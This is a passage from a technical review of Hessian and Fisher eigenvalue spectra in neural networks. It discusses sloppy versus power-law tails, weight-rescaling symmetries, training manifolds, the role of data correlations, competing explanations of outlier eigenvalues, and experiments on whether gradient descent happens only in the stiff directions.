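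This picture fits a sloppy spectrum, but it also fits several of the lookalikes. Ghorbani and colleagues blurred each eigenvalue by about 0.003 to obtain a smooth curve, so eigenvalues of a thousandth, a billionth and exactly zero all fall in the same peak. To tell these cases apart, one has to resolve the small eigenvalues and plot the spectrum on a logarithmic scale.

Although each eigenvalue near zero is small, together they can be too large to ignore. In a 32-layer image classifier without batch normalisation, they made up almost half the total size of all eigenvalues. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a batch of examples. Adding it pulled the largest eigenvalues back towards the rest, so the number of clear outliers depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

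### Even spacing in an image classifier

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) looked directly for sloppiness in an artificial network. The network was a test case in their study of living systems that perform close to optimally although their parameters vary widely. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier with about 270,000 weights, until it classified every training image in CIFAR-10 correctly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then estimated the network's Fisher matrix from 1,500 images, which reduced the problem to a matrix with 15,000 rows.

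The spectrum had a handful of large eigenvalues, as many as there were classes, and below them a long tail whose density (the number of eigenvalues per unit of λ) was close to 1/λ. A density of 1/λ puts the same number of eigenvalues in every decade, which is the even logarithmic spacing of a sloppy model. Bauer and colleagues found this spacing across many decades and many thousands of dimensions, whereas classical sloppy models have tens or hundreds of parameters.

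The tail took this shape during training, as the network lost eigenvalues of moderate size and gained small ones. But Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) showed in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* that wide networks with random weights already have a few huge Fisher eigenvalues and many much smaller ones. The evenly spaced tail is therefore better evidence of learning than the large outliers are.

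Bauer and colleagues then shuffled the labels at random, so the network could only memorise which label went with which image. It again reached a perfect fit, but its spectrum changed in the opposite way, as the number of moderate and large eigenvalues grew during training and the number of the smallest ones fell.

This comparison helps to rule out high confidence as the explanation for the tail. A very confident network has small Fisher eigenvalues because small changes in its weights barely affect its predictions. With two classes, the Fisher matrix contains a factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class, and this factor falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Both of Bauer and colleagues' networks fitted their labels perfectly, but only the one trained on true labels developed the sloppy tail. The networks had the same architecture and images, so the difference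 must come from the relation between images and labels.

A related experiment suggests that the effect of wrong labels depends on the stage of training. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tracks the gradients of a network's last layer as the network learns partly corrupted labels. The wrong labels push variation into directions that were weak or unused, which raises the number of directions that matter. That number falls again once the network has fitted those labels. The rise agrees with the shuffled-label result, but that result includes no similar fall. The shuffled-label experiment also covers a whole network with all labels shuffled, while this one covers a single layer with only some labels wrong.

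Bauer and colleagues' estimate has two weaknesses. The first is that it contains at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, while the network has 270,000 weights. They report that the distribution converges as they add images, especially among the small eigenvalues, which is reassuring but doesn't reveal directions that no sample has reached. The second is that their printed formula for the estimate omits the weighting by the network's own probabilities, although their definition of the Fisher matrix includes it. If the calculation omitted it too, a class to which the network gave almost no probability would count as much as the class it predicted, and the tail could have a different shape. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, by some of the same researchers, uses the weighted formula. It also shows that adding mislabelled images to the calculation can change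 a classifier's leading directions, so a Fisher spectrum depends on the dataset as well as the network.

### A crowded tail in a language model

Meterez and colleagues measured a language model in much greater depth. It had 150 million weights, or 168 million including the layers that convert text into internal signals and back. They trained it on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 8,192, so it is a classifier with 8,192 classes.

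They trained versions of the model with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 text sequences, and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on each matrix. Rounding errors spoiled the results after about 100 steps unless the team kept every earlier vector and repeatedly made each new one perpendicular to all the others. For one version, these vectors took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors. They also tested the method on known artificial spectra and computed an error band for each measured spectrum. Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million to compute the products made no significant difference, even deep in the tail.

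At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The head had about as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary had tokens, just as the image classifier had one stiff direction per class. Its eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal signals into a score for each token. At batch size 1,024, the split disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients. They argue that with large batches, this rescaling can cancel the pattern that produces the head.

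In the tail, the eigenvalues followed a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α), where α was about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The exponent hardly depended on the batch size, or on whether the team included Adam's rescaling in the matrix. The tail's eigenvectors were spread across the different types of layer roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. Neither matrix changed much between the middle and the end of training.

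The Gauss-Newton spectrum is more useful than the Hessian's for judging sloppiness, because here it is also the Fisher spectrum. Some of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative, and for the model trained with large batches, some of these were larger in magnitude than the biggest positive ones after Adam's rescaling. Ghorbani and colleagues had seen something similar in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, where the negative eigenvalues added up to nearly as much as the positive ones in magnitude. Negative eigenvalues also make the spectrum harder to estimate, because the Lanczos method has to resolve both ends before it reaches the small values in the middle.

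The language model's spectrum covers about six decades, which is enough for any of the usual definitions of sloppiness. But eigenvalues that follow a power law are not evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The evidence for the power law also covers a range narrower than six decades. The tails of the different versions matched from about the 100,000th eigenvalue to the ten-millionth, and with an exponent of 0.96, eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 80 over that range. Ten million directions are only 6% of the total, and all the results come from one model size, one architecture and one training algorithm.

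*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports power-law Hessian spectra in both language models and convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet20. The contrast with ResNet20 is therefore probably not just between images and text.

Measurements of larger models do not settle the shape of the tail. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates hundreds of leading eigenvalues for a model with 70 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, using 64-token passages from Wikipedia and ten Lanczos iterations. This gives at most ten Ritz values for 120 billion directions, and by the rule of thumb they resolve eigenvalues only down to about 1% of the largest. The estimate shows large negative eigenvalues, but a sloppy tail, a power law and a block of exact zeros would look much alike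 at that resolution.

Granziol and Juarev call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know what data OpenAI used for training. Their method also depends on the finite step size ε. In tests on a 160-million-parameter model, clear outliers appeared when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the outliers vanished and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. They used 0.0001 for the 120-billion-parameter model.

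### Geometric and power-law decay

The difference between the two tails is easiest to see by counting eigenvalues. Let λᵢ be the i-th largest eigenvalue and N(λ) the number of eigenvalues larger than λ. The density at λ is the rate at which N grows as λ falls.

In an ideal sloppy spectrum, each eigenvalue is a constant fraction r of the one before it. The number of eigenvalues above λ, N(λ), is then about log(λ₁/λ) / log(1/r), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. As λ falls, N(λ) grows at a rate of 1/λ divided by log(1/r), so the density of eigenvalues is proportional to 1/λ and every decade holds the same number of directions. If r is one half, that number is between three and four.

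Now suppose that λᵢ = λ₁/i. Then N(λ) is λ₁/λ, and the density is λ₁/λ². If λ₁ is 1, the first decade, from 1 down to 0.1, contains 10 directions, and the next two contain 90 and 900. Each lower decade has about ten times as many directions, each about a tenth as stiff, so every decade adds about the same amount to the sum of the eigenvalues.

More generally, if λᵢ falls as i^(−α), the density is proportional to 1/λ^(1 + 1/α), and each decade holds 10^(1/α) times as many directions as the decade above it. This factor is 11 for α = 0.96 and 35 for α = 0.65. As α increases, the density approaches 1/λ.

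When every weight gets a small random nudge, the expected change in the network's predictions is proportional to the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues, and each direction contributes in proportion to its eigenvalue. The table gives the share that the stiffest directions contribute, calculated for four idealized spectra of ten million directions each rather than measured in real networks.

| How the eigenvalues fall | Density | Share of the first 10 | Share of the first 1,000 | Directions needed for 90% |
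|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is half the one before | 1/λ | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 4 |
| As 1/i | 1/λ² | 18% | 45% | 1.9 million |
| As 1/i^0.96 | 1/λ^2.04 | 13% | 37% | 2.9 million |
| As 1/i^0.65 | 1/λ^2.54 | 0.5% | 4% | 7.4 million |

A real network would give different shares, because the head of its spectrum may not follow the same law as the tail. The last row is also only a rough guide to the measured Hessian, because negative eigenvalues would cancel part of the total.

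The first row looks so compact because r is one half, which a density of 1/λ does not guarantee. In any geometric spectrum that runs far enough down, the top three decades hold 99.9% of the total, but the number of directions in those decades depends on r. If 15,000 eigenvalues were evenly spaced over ten decades, with 1,500 in each, it would take 4,500 directions to reach 99.9%. Bauer and colleagues' tail has thousands of dimensions, so it is closer to this case than to the first row. The eigenvalues in the tail have sloppy spacing, but the spectrum has few stiff directions only if one counts just the outliers.

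The estimation method could explain some of the disagreement. In a 1/i spectrum, the top four decades of eigenvalues hold 10,000 directions and the fifth adds 90,000. An estimate with at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues cannot include most of those 90,000, so it could miss a growing tail. The convergence that Bauer and colleagues report counts against this explanation. Running a deep Lanczos estimate on the Fisher matrix of the same ResNet20 would be a firmer test.

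### How many directions are "few"?

When the spectrum has no gap, the number of stiff directions depends on how large a change in the predictions one tolerates, and the shape of the spectrum determines how strongly. For a step of fixed length, making the tolerance ten times smaller lowers the eigenvalue cutoff for stiff directions by the same factor. This adds three or four directions if each eigenvalue is half the one before, but multiplies their number by ten if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i. For a spectrum like the language model's tail, a claim that there are few stiff directions means little without a stated tolerance.

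One can also set a threshold by performance. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization* does this for a 20-layer image classifier by removing a layer's weaker directions. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for near-maximum accuracy on ordinary photographs. In the last layer, the top 5% of directions held nearly all the information relevant to the predictions. These numbers are small, but each applies to a single layer with the other layers intact, and a harder test of performance might require more directions.

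The closest thing to a gap in these spectra is the break between head and tail, which leaves 10 directions in the head for ResNet20 and about 8,192 for the language model. The second number is only 0.005% of the model's weights, but that is still many directions to explain one by one. At the largest batch size there is no break, so the list has no clear cutoff. Where there is a break, it falls at the number of possible answers, which is set by the network's output layer before training.

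## Does the low dimension come from coordinates, data or architecture?

Researchers compute these spectra with respect to a network's weights, but many different sets of weights give the same function. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different spectra, so some of the pattern may come from the choice of weights rather than from what the network has learned.

### Rescaling the weights

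The smallest example is a model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If the product should be 1, the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a product of 1, so they compute the same function and have zero loss. At any such point, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of zero and one equal to w₁² + w₂². The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). A step of length 0.1 in the stiff direction raises the loss by about 0.01 at the first point and by 0.5 at the second.

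*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as one likes without changing any prediction. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. This rescaling divides the part of the Hessian for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies the part for the outgoing weights by α².

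Dinh and colleagues were arguing against the idea that networks do well on new data because training ends in a "flat" region, where the loss curves little. Performance on new data depends only on the function, so the largest eigenvalue cannot explain it. Flatness can also be measured by the volume of the connected region where the loss stays below some threshold, but they proved that this volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero weights. In the two-weight example, the valley around w₁w₂ = 1 narrows as w₁ grows, but so slowly that its total area is infinite.

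Rescaling can produce a spectrum that looks sloppy. One example is a model made of six copies of the two-weight model side by side. In the first copy w₁ is 1, in each later copy it is √10 times larger than in the one before, and w₂ is always 1/w₁. The nonzero eigenvalues are then 2, 10.1, 100.01 and roughly 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which are nearly evenly spaced on a log scale over almost five decades. If every weight is 1 instead, the outputs are the same but all six eigenvalues are 2.

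In practice, training does not end at arbitrary points. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged, and this difference is 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so a run that starts with two weights of similar size cannot end there. Spectra from similar training runs can therefore be compared. Some features of the spectrum also change little when the coordinates change. In the 150-million-weight language model, for example, the exponent of the tail hardly changed when the matrix included Adam's rescaling.

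Sharpness depends on the dataset as well as the weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) presents evidence that the solutions networks find with large datasets look sharp in the loss computed on a smaller dataset. In its high-dimensional experiments, no flat solution performed as well as these sharp ones.

### Exact zeros and small eigenvalues

The zero eigenvalue in the two-weight example does not depend on the coordinates. It is zero at both points because moving along the valley does not change the loss. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, states the general rule that the directions with zero eigenvalues stay the same however one measures lengths in weight space, while the other eigenvalues change. Rescaling can therefore make a small eigenvalue large only if it is not exactly zero.

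Some zero eigenvalues come from known symmetries. At a minimum of the loss, each hidden ReLU unit contributes one through the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used. Softmax contributes at least one for each unit in the last hidden layer, even away from a minimum, because raising every class's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, these two symmetries account for only about 3,000 zeros, but there are a million weights between those layers alone.

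The other zeros have less obvious causes. One of Arjevani's test cases is a three-layer ReLU network with d inputs, d units in each hidden layer and one output. When all the weights and biases into the second hidden layer are positive, the units in that layer are always on, so the layer is linear and many different weights give the same output. The Hessian then has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues, and in general none of them comes from the usual symmetries. Such zeros remain when the examples outnumber the weights, so a shortage of data does not explain them. They disappear when ReLU is replaced with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

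The eigenvalues of sloppy directions are small but not zero, so they are exactly the ones that rescaling can change.

### Comparing predictions instead of weights

One answer to the coordinate objection is to compare networks' predictions instead of their weights. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two networks' predictions depends only on the functions they compute, as Dinh and colleagues themselves point out. Networks with different architectures can then be represented as points in the same prediction space, even though their weights cannot be compared.

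Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. The architectures included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and transformers, with 0.3 million to 44 million weights. They also varied the training algorithm, learning rate, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and random starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 stages of training, which gave 151,407 models after they removed failed runs. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, each model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

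They measured the distance between two models u and v by the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the N images:

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √[pᵤ(c) pᵥ(c)]

Here pᵤ(c) is the probability that model u gives to class c for image n. Suppose one model gives two classes 90% and 10%. Its distance from a model that gives 80% and 20% is 0.010, and its distance from one that gives 50% each is 0.11. For small changes, this distance is about a quarter of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it leads to the same Fisher matrix. The logarithm keeps the distance from leveling off when two models differ on many images, as some other distances do.

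Mao and colleagues used intensive principal component analysis to find out how many dimensions the models occupy. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which a cloud of points varies most. The intensive version starts from the table of distances between all pairs of models, subtracts the averages of its rows and columns, and computes the eigenvalues of the result, each of which corresponds to one axis. Some eigenvalues are negative, and differences along those axes reduce the squared distance between two models. All the axes together reproduce the original distances exactly.

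| Predictions compared | Explained stress, 3 dimensions | Explained stress, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

The ImageNet experiment used fewer models, 792 from three architectures, but its prediction space was larger, with about 50 million dimensions (50,000 images times 1,000 classes).

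The trajectories were also similar to one another. Architecture was the main source of differences between them, followed by the training algorithm and batch size. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of updates. But a few principal components could not describe the weights across runs of the same configuration that started from different initial weights.

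### What does "76% of the stress" mean?

Explained stress is similar to the share of variance that a few axes explain, but its formula uses the squares of the eigenvalues:

explained stress = 1 − √(sum of squares of the omitted eigenvalues / sum of squares of all eigenvalues)

Squaring gives large eigenvalues much more influence. Suppose a table of distances has one eigenvalue of 10 and a thousand of 0.1. The large eigenvalue makes up only 9% of the total but explains 70% of the stress. A high percentage of explained stress therefore means that a few axes dominate the layout of the models, but many small differences could still matter a great deal together.

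Mao and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which adds up the errors in the distances themselves. By this measure, ten dimensions preserved only 56% of the distances between models on the CIFAR-10 test images.

Working in prediction space removes the dependence on weights, but the stress still depends on the choice of distance, dataset and models. Ordinary principal component analysis of the same predictions explains 91% of the variance in three dimensions, but it places the models differently. For example, it shows large differences between architectures whose paths are close in Bhattacharyya distance.

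The leading axes have an interpretation. Mao and colleagues built a second set of axes from four points: "ignorance", where every class has equal probability; "truth", where every image has its correct label with certainty; and two averages of models, early and late in training. When they excluded models that had strayed far from the truth, the new axes preserved distances about as well as the first eight original axes.

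They suggest that the manifold is thin because all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard images last. This is a clear explanation of the dominant directions, but it concerns how far a network has got in fitting the dataset, not the computation it uses to recognise a particular class.

### Model manifold and training manifold

In a classical sloppy model, the whole model manifold is thin because the model can produce only smooth curves. Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so they have no such limit. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that a deep classifier's model manifold fills the entire space of possible predictions, so it is not a hyper-ribbon. Only the training manifold, the part that training runs pass through, is thin.

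This difference matters for the manifold boundary method, which needs an edge of the model manifold close to the best fit. A thin training manifold is no reason to expect such an edge, because networks could make predictions far outside the training manifold that ordinary training does not reach.

Steepest descent probably doesn't fully explain the low dimension. The shortest path from ignorance to truth improves the predictions for every image at the same rate. None of the networks followed this path, but Mao and colleagues found that the same few axes describe it well. They proposed two other causes, the structure of the data and the fact that training usually starts near ignorance.

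### Sloppy data

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. If two pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. The pixels' average varies a lot from image to image, but their difference hardly varies. For a linear model trained with squared error on these two pixels, the correlation matrix is also the Hessian. The weight on the difference is then a sloppy direction, because changing it barely changes the model's error.

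In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix in typical classification datasets drop sharply at first, and then a large number of small ones spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a huge range. The Hessian and Fisher matrix have the same kind of spectrum in networks trained on such data, including a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

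They also proved that the sum of each matrix's eigenvalues is at most a constant times the corresponding sum for the data, as Yang and colleagues describe in their conference slides. But this bound does not determine how the eigenvalues are spaced, since equal eigenvalues could also satisfy it.

Experiments that change the data provide stronger evidence. In *The Role of Data in the Sloppiness of Deep Networks*, Chaudhari, Yang and Mao report that networks trained on synthetic data without this structure do not have sloppy spectra. Earlier, Sagun and colleagues had kept the architecture the same and replaced images of digits with random patterns, which changed the Hessian spectrum both before and after training.

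The exact shape of the data's spectrum is less certain. Mao and colleagues (2025) found eigenvalues spaced nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale for images, bird sounds and text. They represented the text by the output of BERT, so the text spectrum partly reflects that trained network. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that Levi and Oz found about ten large eigenvalues in several datasets, followed by a long power-law stretch and then a tail of small eigenvalues. A power law in the data would fit the language model's power-law tail better than even spacing would, but neither result shows that one causes the other.

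### When does training stay on a thin manifold?

Mao and colleagues used linear models to work out how data and starting weights shape the training manifold. Linear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 do not fit the images perfectly, but they follow paths similar to those of deep networks. Axes computed only from the linear models also describe the deep networks fairly well.

Their analysis covers linear regression with more weights than examples. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples, α the learning rate, and K the matrix of correlations between examples, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the input correlation matrix. Each step of gradient descent multiplies r by M = I − αK, where I is the identity matrix. Each step therefore multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector of K by 1 − αλᵢ, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

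In the idealised sloppy data, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and each later one is e^(−c) times the one before it, where c is the slope of the data. With c = 0.5 and a learning rate close to 1, the model learns the first direction almost at once. The error along the 11th direction takes about 150 steps to shrink by a factor of e, and the error along the 21st takes about 22,000.

The spread of the training manifold is the covariance of the errors over all steps and all random starts. With a very large number of starts, it has three parts:

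P = P_target + P_start − P_mean

P_target = (1/T) Σₜ Mᵗ y yᵀ Mᵗ

P_start = (σ_w²/T) Σₜ M²ᵗ K

Here y is the list of correct outputs, T the number of training steps and σ_w the typical size of a starting weight. P_target describes the route that all runs share towards the correct outputs, and P_start describes the scatter caused by different starting weights. P_mean removes the average error and has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which becomes small in long runs.

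The shared route extends little in most directions, for a reason that also applies to classical sloppy models. Its position along direction i at step t is proportional to (1 − αλᵢ)ᵗ. These numbers form a Vandermonde matrix, the same kind that makes the widths shrink rapidly for smooth curves. Mao and colleagues prove a bound on how fast the eigenvalues of P_target must fall. With 50 examples and a slope of 0.2, the 21st eigenvalue is at most about a thousandth of the largest. In their calculations, the eigenvalues typically fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

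P_start has a different shape, with eigenvalues that are roughly equal for the directions the model has had time to learn and fall quickly after that. The number of learned directions after T steps is about log(2αT)/c. With a slope c of 0.5 and a learning rate α near 1, this is 15 directions after 1,000 steps and 29 after a million. With a slope of 0.1, the counts are 76 and 145, provided there are that many examples.

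The thickness of the manifold therefore depends on the slope of the data, the length of training, and the ratio of the true weights' size to that of the starting weights. Mao and colleagues' phase diagram shows how many dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the variance as these quantities change.

- If the starting weights are small compared with the true ones, the shared route dominates and the manifold is thin for most slopes and training times. At ratios above about nine, there is a connected region where fewer than three dimensions are enough.
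- If the starting weights are large and the slope is gentle, the manifold has many dimensions however long training lasts.
- If the starting weights are large and the slope is steep, short runs can stay on a thin manifold, but they do not fit the data well. The training time at which the manifold thickens grows exponentially with the slope.

The diagram helps to explain an experiment that seems to contradict the data explanation. Mao and colleagues (2023) created inputs with 200 features, either with a sloppy correlation matrix or with no correlations. They then trained networks to match labels assigned by a small random network. When training began near ignorance, ten dimensions explained at least 87% of the stress for both kinds of data, so small starting weights were enough to make the manifold thin.

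When the networks began at ten widely separated points, each a set of confident random predictions, the runs trained on sloppy data quickly joined the same manifold. Those trained on uncorrelated data stayed more clearly apart, though ten dimensions still explained 85% of the stress.

A thin training manifold is therefore weak evidence for a sloppy Fisher spectrum. Uncorrelated data gave a thin manifold in this experiment, but Chaudhari and colleagues report that networks trained on non-sloppy data lack sloppy spectra. The two can differ because the manifold only describes where training goes, while the Fisher matrix measures how any small change to the weights would affect the network's predictions.

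A linear model's Hessian depends only on the inputs, so shuffling the labels cannot change it. But Bauer and colleagues found that the evenly spaced tail appeared in ResNet20 with true labels and not with shuffled ones. Input correlations may be necessary for that tail, but they are not sufficient, so the linear analysis cannot fully explain it.

The effects of data and architecture also can't be fully separated. Mao and colleagues extend the analysis to kernel methods, which compare examples through a fixed similarity function instead of raw correlations. Some of these functions produce a sloppy matrix K from inputs that are not sloppy. If a network's architecture acts like such a function, it could produce sloppiness even when the data are not sloppy.

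### Where do the outliers come from?

The linear analysis has a single output and no classes, so it cannot explain why a classifier's spectrum has about as many large outlier eigenvalues as classes. Three other accounts address these outliers directly.

#### Class averages

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) attributes the few large eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix to class averages. The matrix is an average of outer products of gradients, and examples of the same class tend to have similar gradients. Suppose there are ten equally common classes whose average gradients are perpendicular and have length 10, and individual gradients vary around these averages with variance 0.01 in every direction. The matrix then has ten eigenvalues of 10.01, and the rest are 0.01.

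If the average gradients have length 0.1 instead, the ten eigenvalues are 0.011 and hardly stand out. The classes still differ, but this is no longer visible in the spectrum. Papyan therefore recommends studying the averages directly and argues that they explain the spectrum.

Papyan's account also implies that there should be no separate outliers when the classes outnumber the dimensions of a layer's internal signals. The language model with 8,192 possible tokens tests this, because its input and output layers have about 18 million weights in total, which limits its internal signals to about 2,200 dimensions. At small batch sizes, its spectrum still had a break at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. This shows that the number of classes can affect the spectrum even where Papyan expects no outliers. It does not refute his account, because the break was between two parts of a continuous spectrum,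 not between a continuous spectrum and a set of isolated outliers.

#### Depth

In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove that a gap between eigenvalues can appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They study networks of L linear layers trained with squared error on a task that uses r input directions and r output directions, all equally important. After training from carefully balanced starting weights, the nonzero eigenvalues form two groups, and those in the upper group are about L times as large as those in the lower.

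The two-weight model shows where the factor L comes from. At (1, 1) its stiff eigenvalue is 2 because each of its two layers contributes 1. With L layers and all weights equal to 1, the eigenvalue is L. In a wider network, every layer can adjust the connection between an input direction and an output direction if the task already uses both. If the task uses only one of them, only one layer, either the first or the last, can create the connection, so the eigenvalue is 1.

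Deng and colleagues checked this with a three-layer network that had 10 inputs, 16 outputs and 920 weights, on a task with r = 4. As the theory predicts, 16 eigenvalues were about three times as large as another 72, and the rest were near zero. The ratio also matched the number of layers for depths from two to seven, including in networks with a nonlinear function, tanh, after each layer.

However, "Depth, not data" overstates the result. By the same formula, the lower group is empty if the task uses every input and output direction, so depth determines the size of the gap only when the task creates one. The effect is also too small to explain real spectra, which span several orders of magnitude, because 20 layers would produce only a factor of 20. Deng and colleagues themselves describe unbalanced data as sufficient but not necessary for a gap.

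#### Broken symmetry

Arjevani explains the outliers by comparing a network with a nearby, more symmetrical case. If three classes are interchangeable, for example, a matrix that describes them must have one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. With 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. Changing the diagonal to 2, 2.1 and 1.9 breaks the symmetry and splits the equal pair slightly, giving eigenvalues of 4.00, 1.06 and 0.94. In general, k interchangeable classes give k − 1 equal eigenvalues, which separate when the symmetry breaks.

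He works this out for small ReLU networks that learn to tell clusters of points apart. One of them has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, two outputs and 18 parameters. Without the last layer's biases, it has 16, and the Hessian at the solutions he studies has 10 zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal nonzero ones. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs and adds two zeros, so the full network's Hessian has 12 zero eigenvalues, one pair and four single eigenvalues.

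The symmetrical case replaces k randomly placed clusters with k clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. For the solutions analysed in this case, at most 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay clearly above zero. When the centres return to their original positions, one group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues splits into k − 1 outliers.

Arjevani also criticises explanations that depend on counting classes. He trained a network with one output to sum its positive inputs. This task has no classes and the inputs are uncorrelated, yet the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Theories that treat the Hessian as a large random matrix don't account for the same clusters appearing in networks with only a few units.

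His exact results cover small networks with artificial data, at solutions he can write down. He reports numerical evidence of the same pattern in networks trained on real images. He only sketches how the theory would apply to transformers and other deep architectures, and detailed accounts are still in preparation.

### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts give different answers for a classifier with ten classes and for inputs without correlations.

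| Account | Outliers with ten classes | Uncorrelated inputs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input correlations | No definite number | All nonzero eigenvalues equal in a linear model | Shuffling the labels changes the spectrum |
| Class averages | About 10, if the averages are large | Outliers remain if the averages are large | Regression has outliers without classes |
| Depth | Up to 100, if the formula carries over | Two groups, with a ratio equal to the number of layers | The gap is too small |
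| Broken symmetry | 9 | Clusters and outliers remain | Exact results only for simple cases |

ResNet20 has a handful of large eigenvalues, matching the number of classes. This is evidence against the depth formula as an explanation of how many there are, because the formula predicts r² large eigenvalues, or 100 for ten independent outputs. Counts of nine and ten are much harder to tell apart, because the smallest outlier may lie close to the rest of the spectrum. Regression is a clearer test between the class-average and broken-symmetry explanations, and it favors Arjevani's account.

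Results for uncorrelated inputs seem to conflict because they concern different parts of the spectrum. Chaudhari and colleagues found that sloppiness disappears without correlations in the data, while Deng and colleagues and Arjevani found that gaps and outliers remain. Input correlations are the best-supported explanation for a long tail of eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, but the task and the architecture can produce a few large eigenvalues without such correlations.

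None of the three accounts of outliers explains an evenly spaced tail. Class averages account for a limited number of directions, and depth gives two groups of nearly equal eigenvalues. Arjevani does derive a tail in one related case, the kernel of an infinitely wide network on two clusters of points. The kernel's eigenvalues fall in proportion to 1/j², where j is their rank. This is a power law rather than the geometric decay of an ideal sloppy model.

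## Does learning happen only in the stiff directions?

A classifier's spectrum usually has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. If those few stiff directions contained everything the network learns, training would not need the rest of weight space. Researchers have tested this by measuring where the gradient points and by confining training to a few directions.

### Where the gradient points

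*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the span of the k stiffest Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, this fraction started small and soon rose close to 1. The span changed little after about 100 steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

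For a wider range of networks, they used a measure that takes less compute, the overlap between the gradient g and the product Hg. It ranged from 0.86 for networks trained on random labels to 0.99 for a regression task. They estimated that the overlap would be about 0.87 for a random vector within the stiff span and far lower for a random vector in the whole weight space.

A small gradient step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If 90% of that squared length lies in the stiff span, a step using only the gradient's component in that span should achieve about 90% of the reduction. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in "a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". But their argument covers only a single step, and they warned that repeated steps of this kind might change the spectrum or make the span start changing again.

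### Training with and without the stiff directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the experiment. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step. Their main tests covered a fully connected network on 5,000 digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences. They trained each network normally until the part of the gradient in the stiff span averaged more than 95% of its length, and then switched to one of two variants:

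- Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update that lies in the stiff span.
- Bulk-SGD removes that part and keeps the rest.

They recomputed the eigenvectors at every step. With Dom-SGD, the training loss stopped falling and in long runs slowly rose. Bulk-SGD discards most of each update, yet it reduced the loss as fast as ordinary SGD. At the switch, the convolutional network had reached only about 53% accuracy on its training images and the transformer 69%, so both still had plenty to learn. Dom-SGD also stalled with the cross-entropy loss and on two standard image classifiers.

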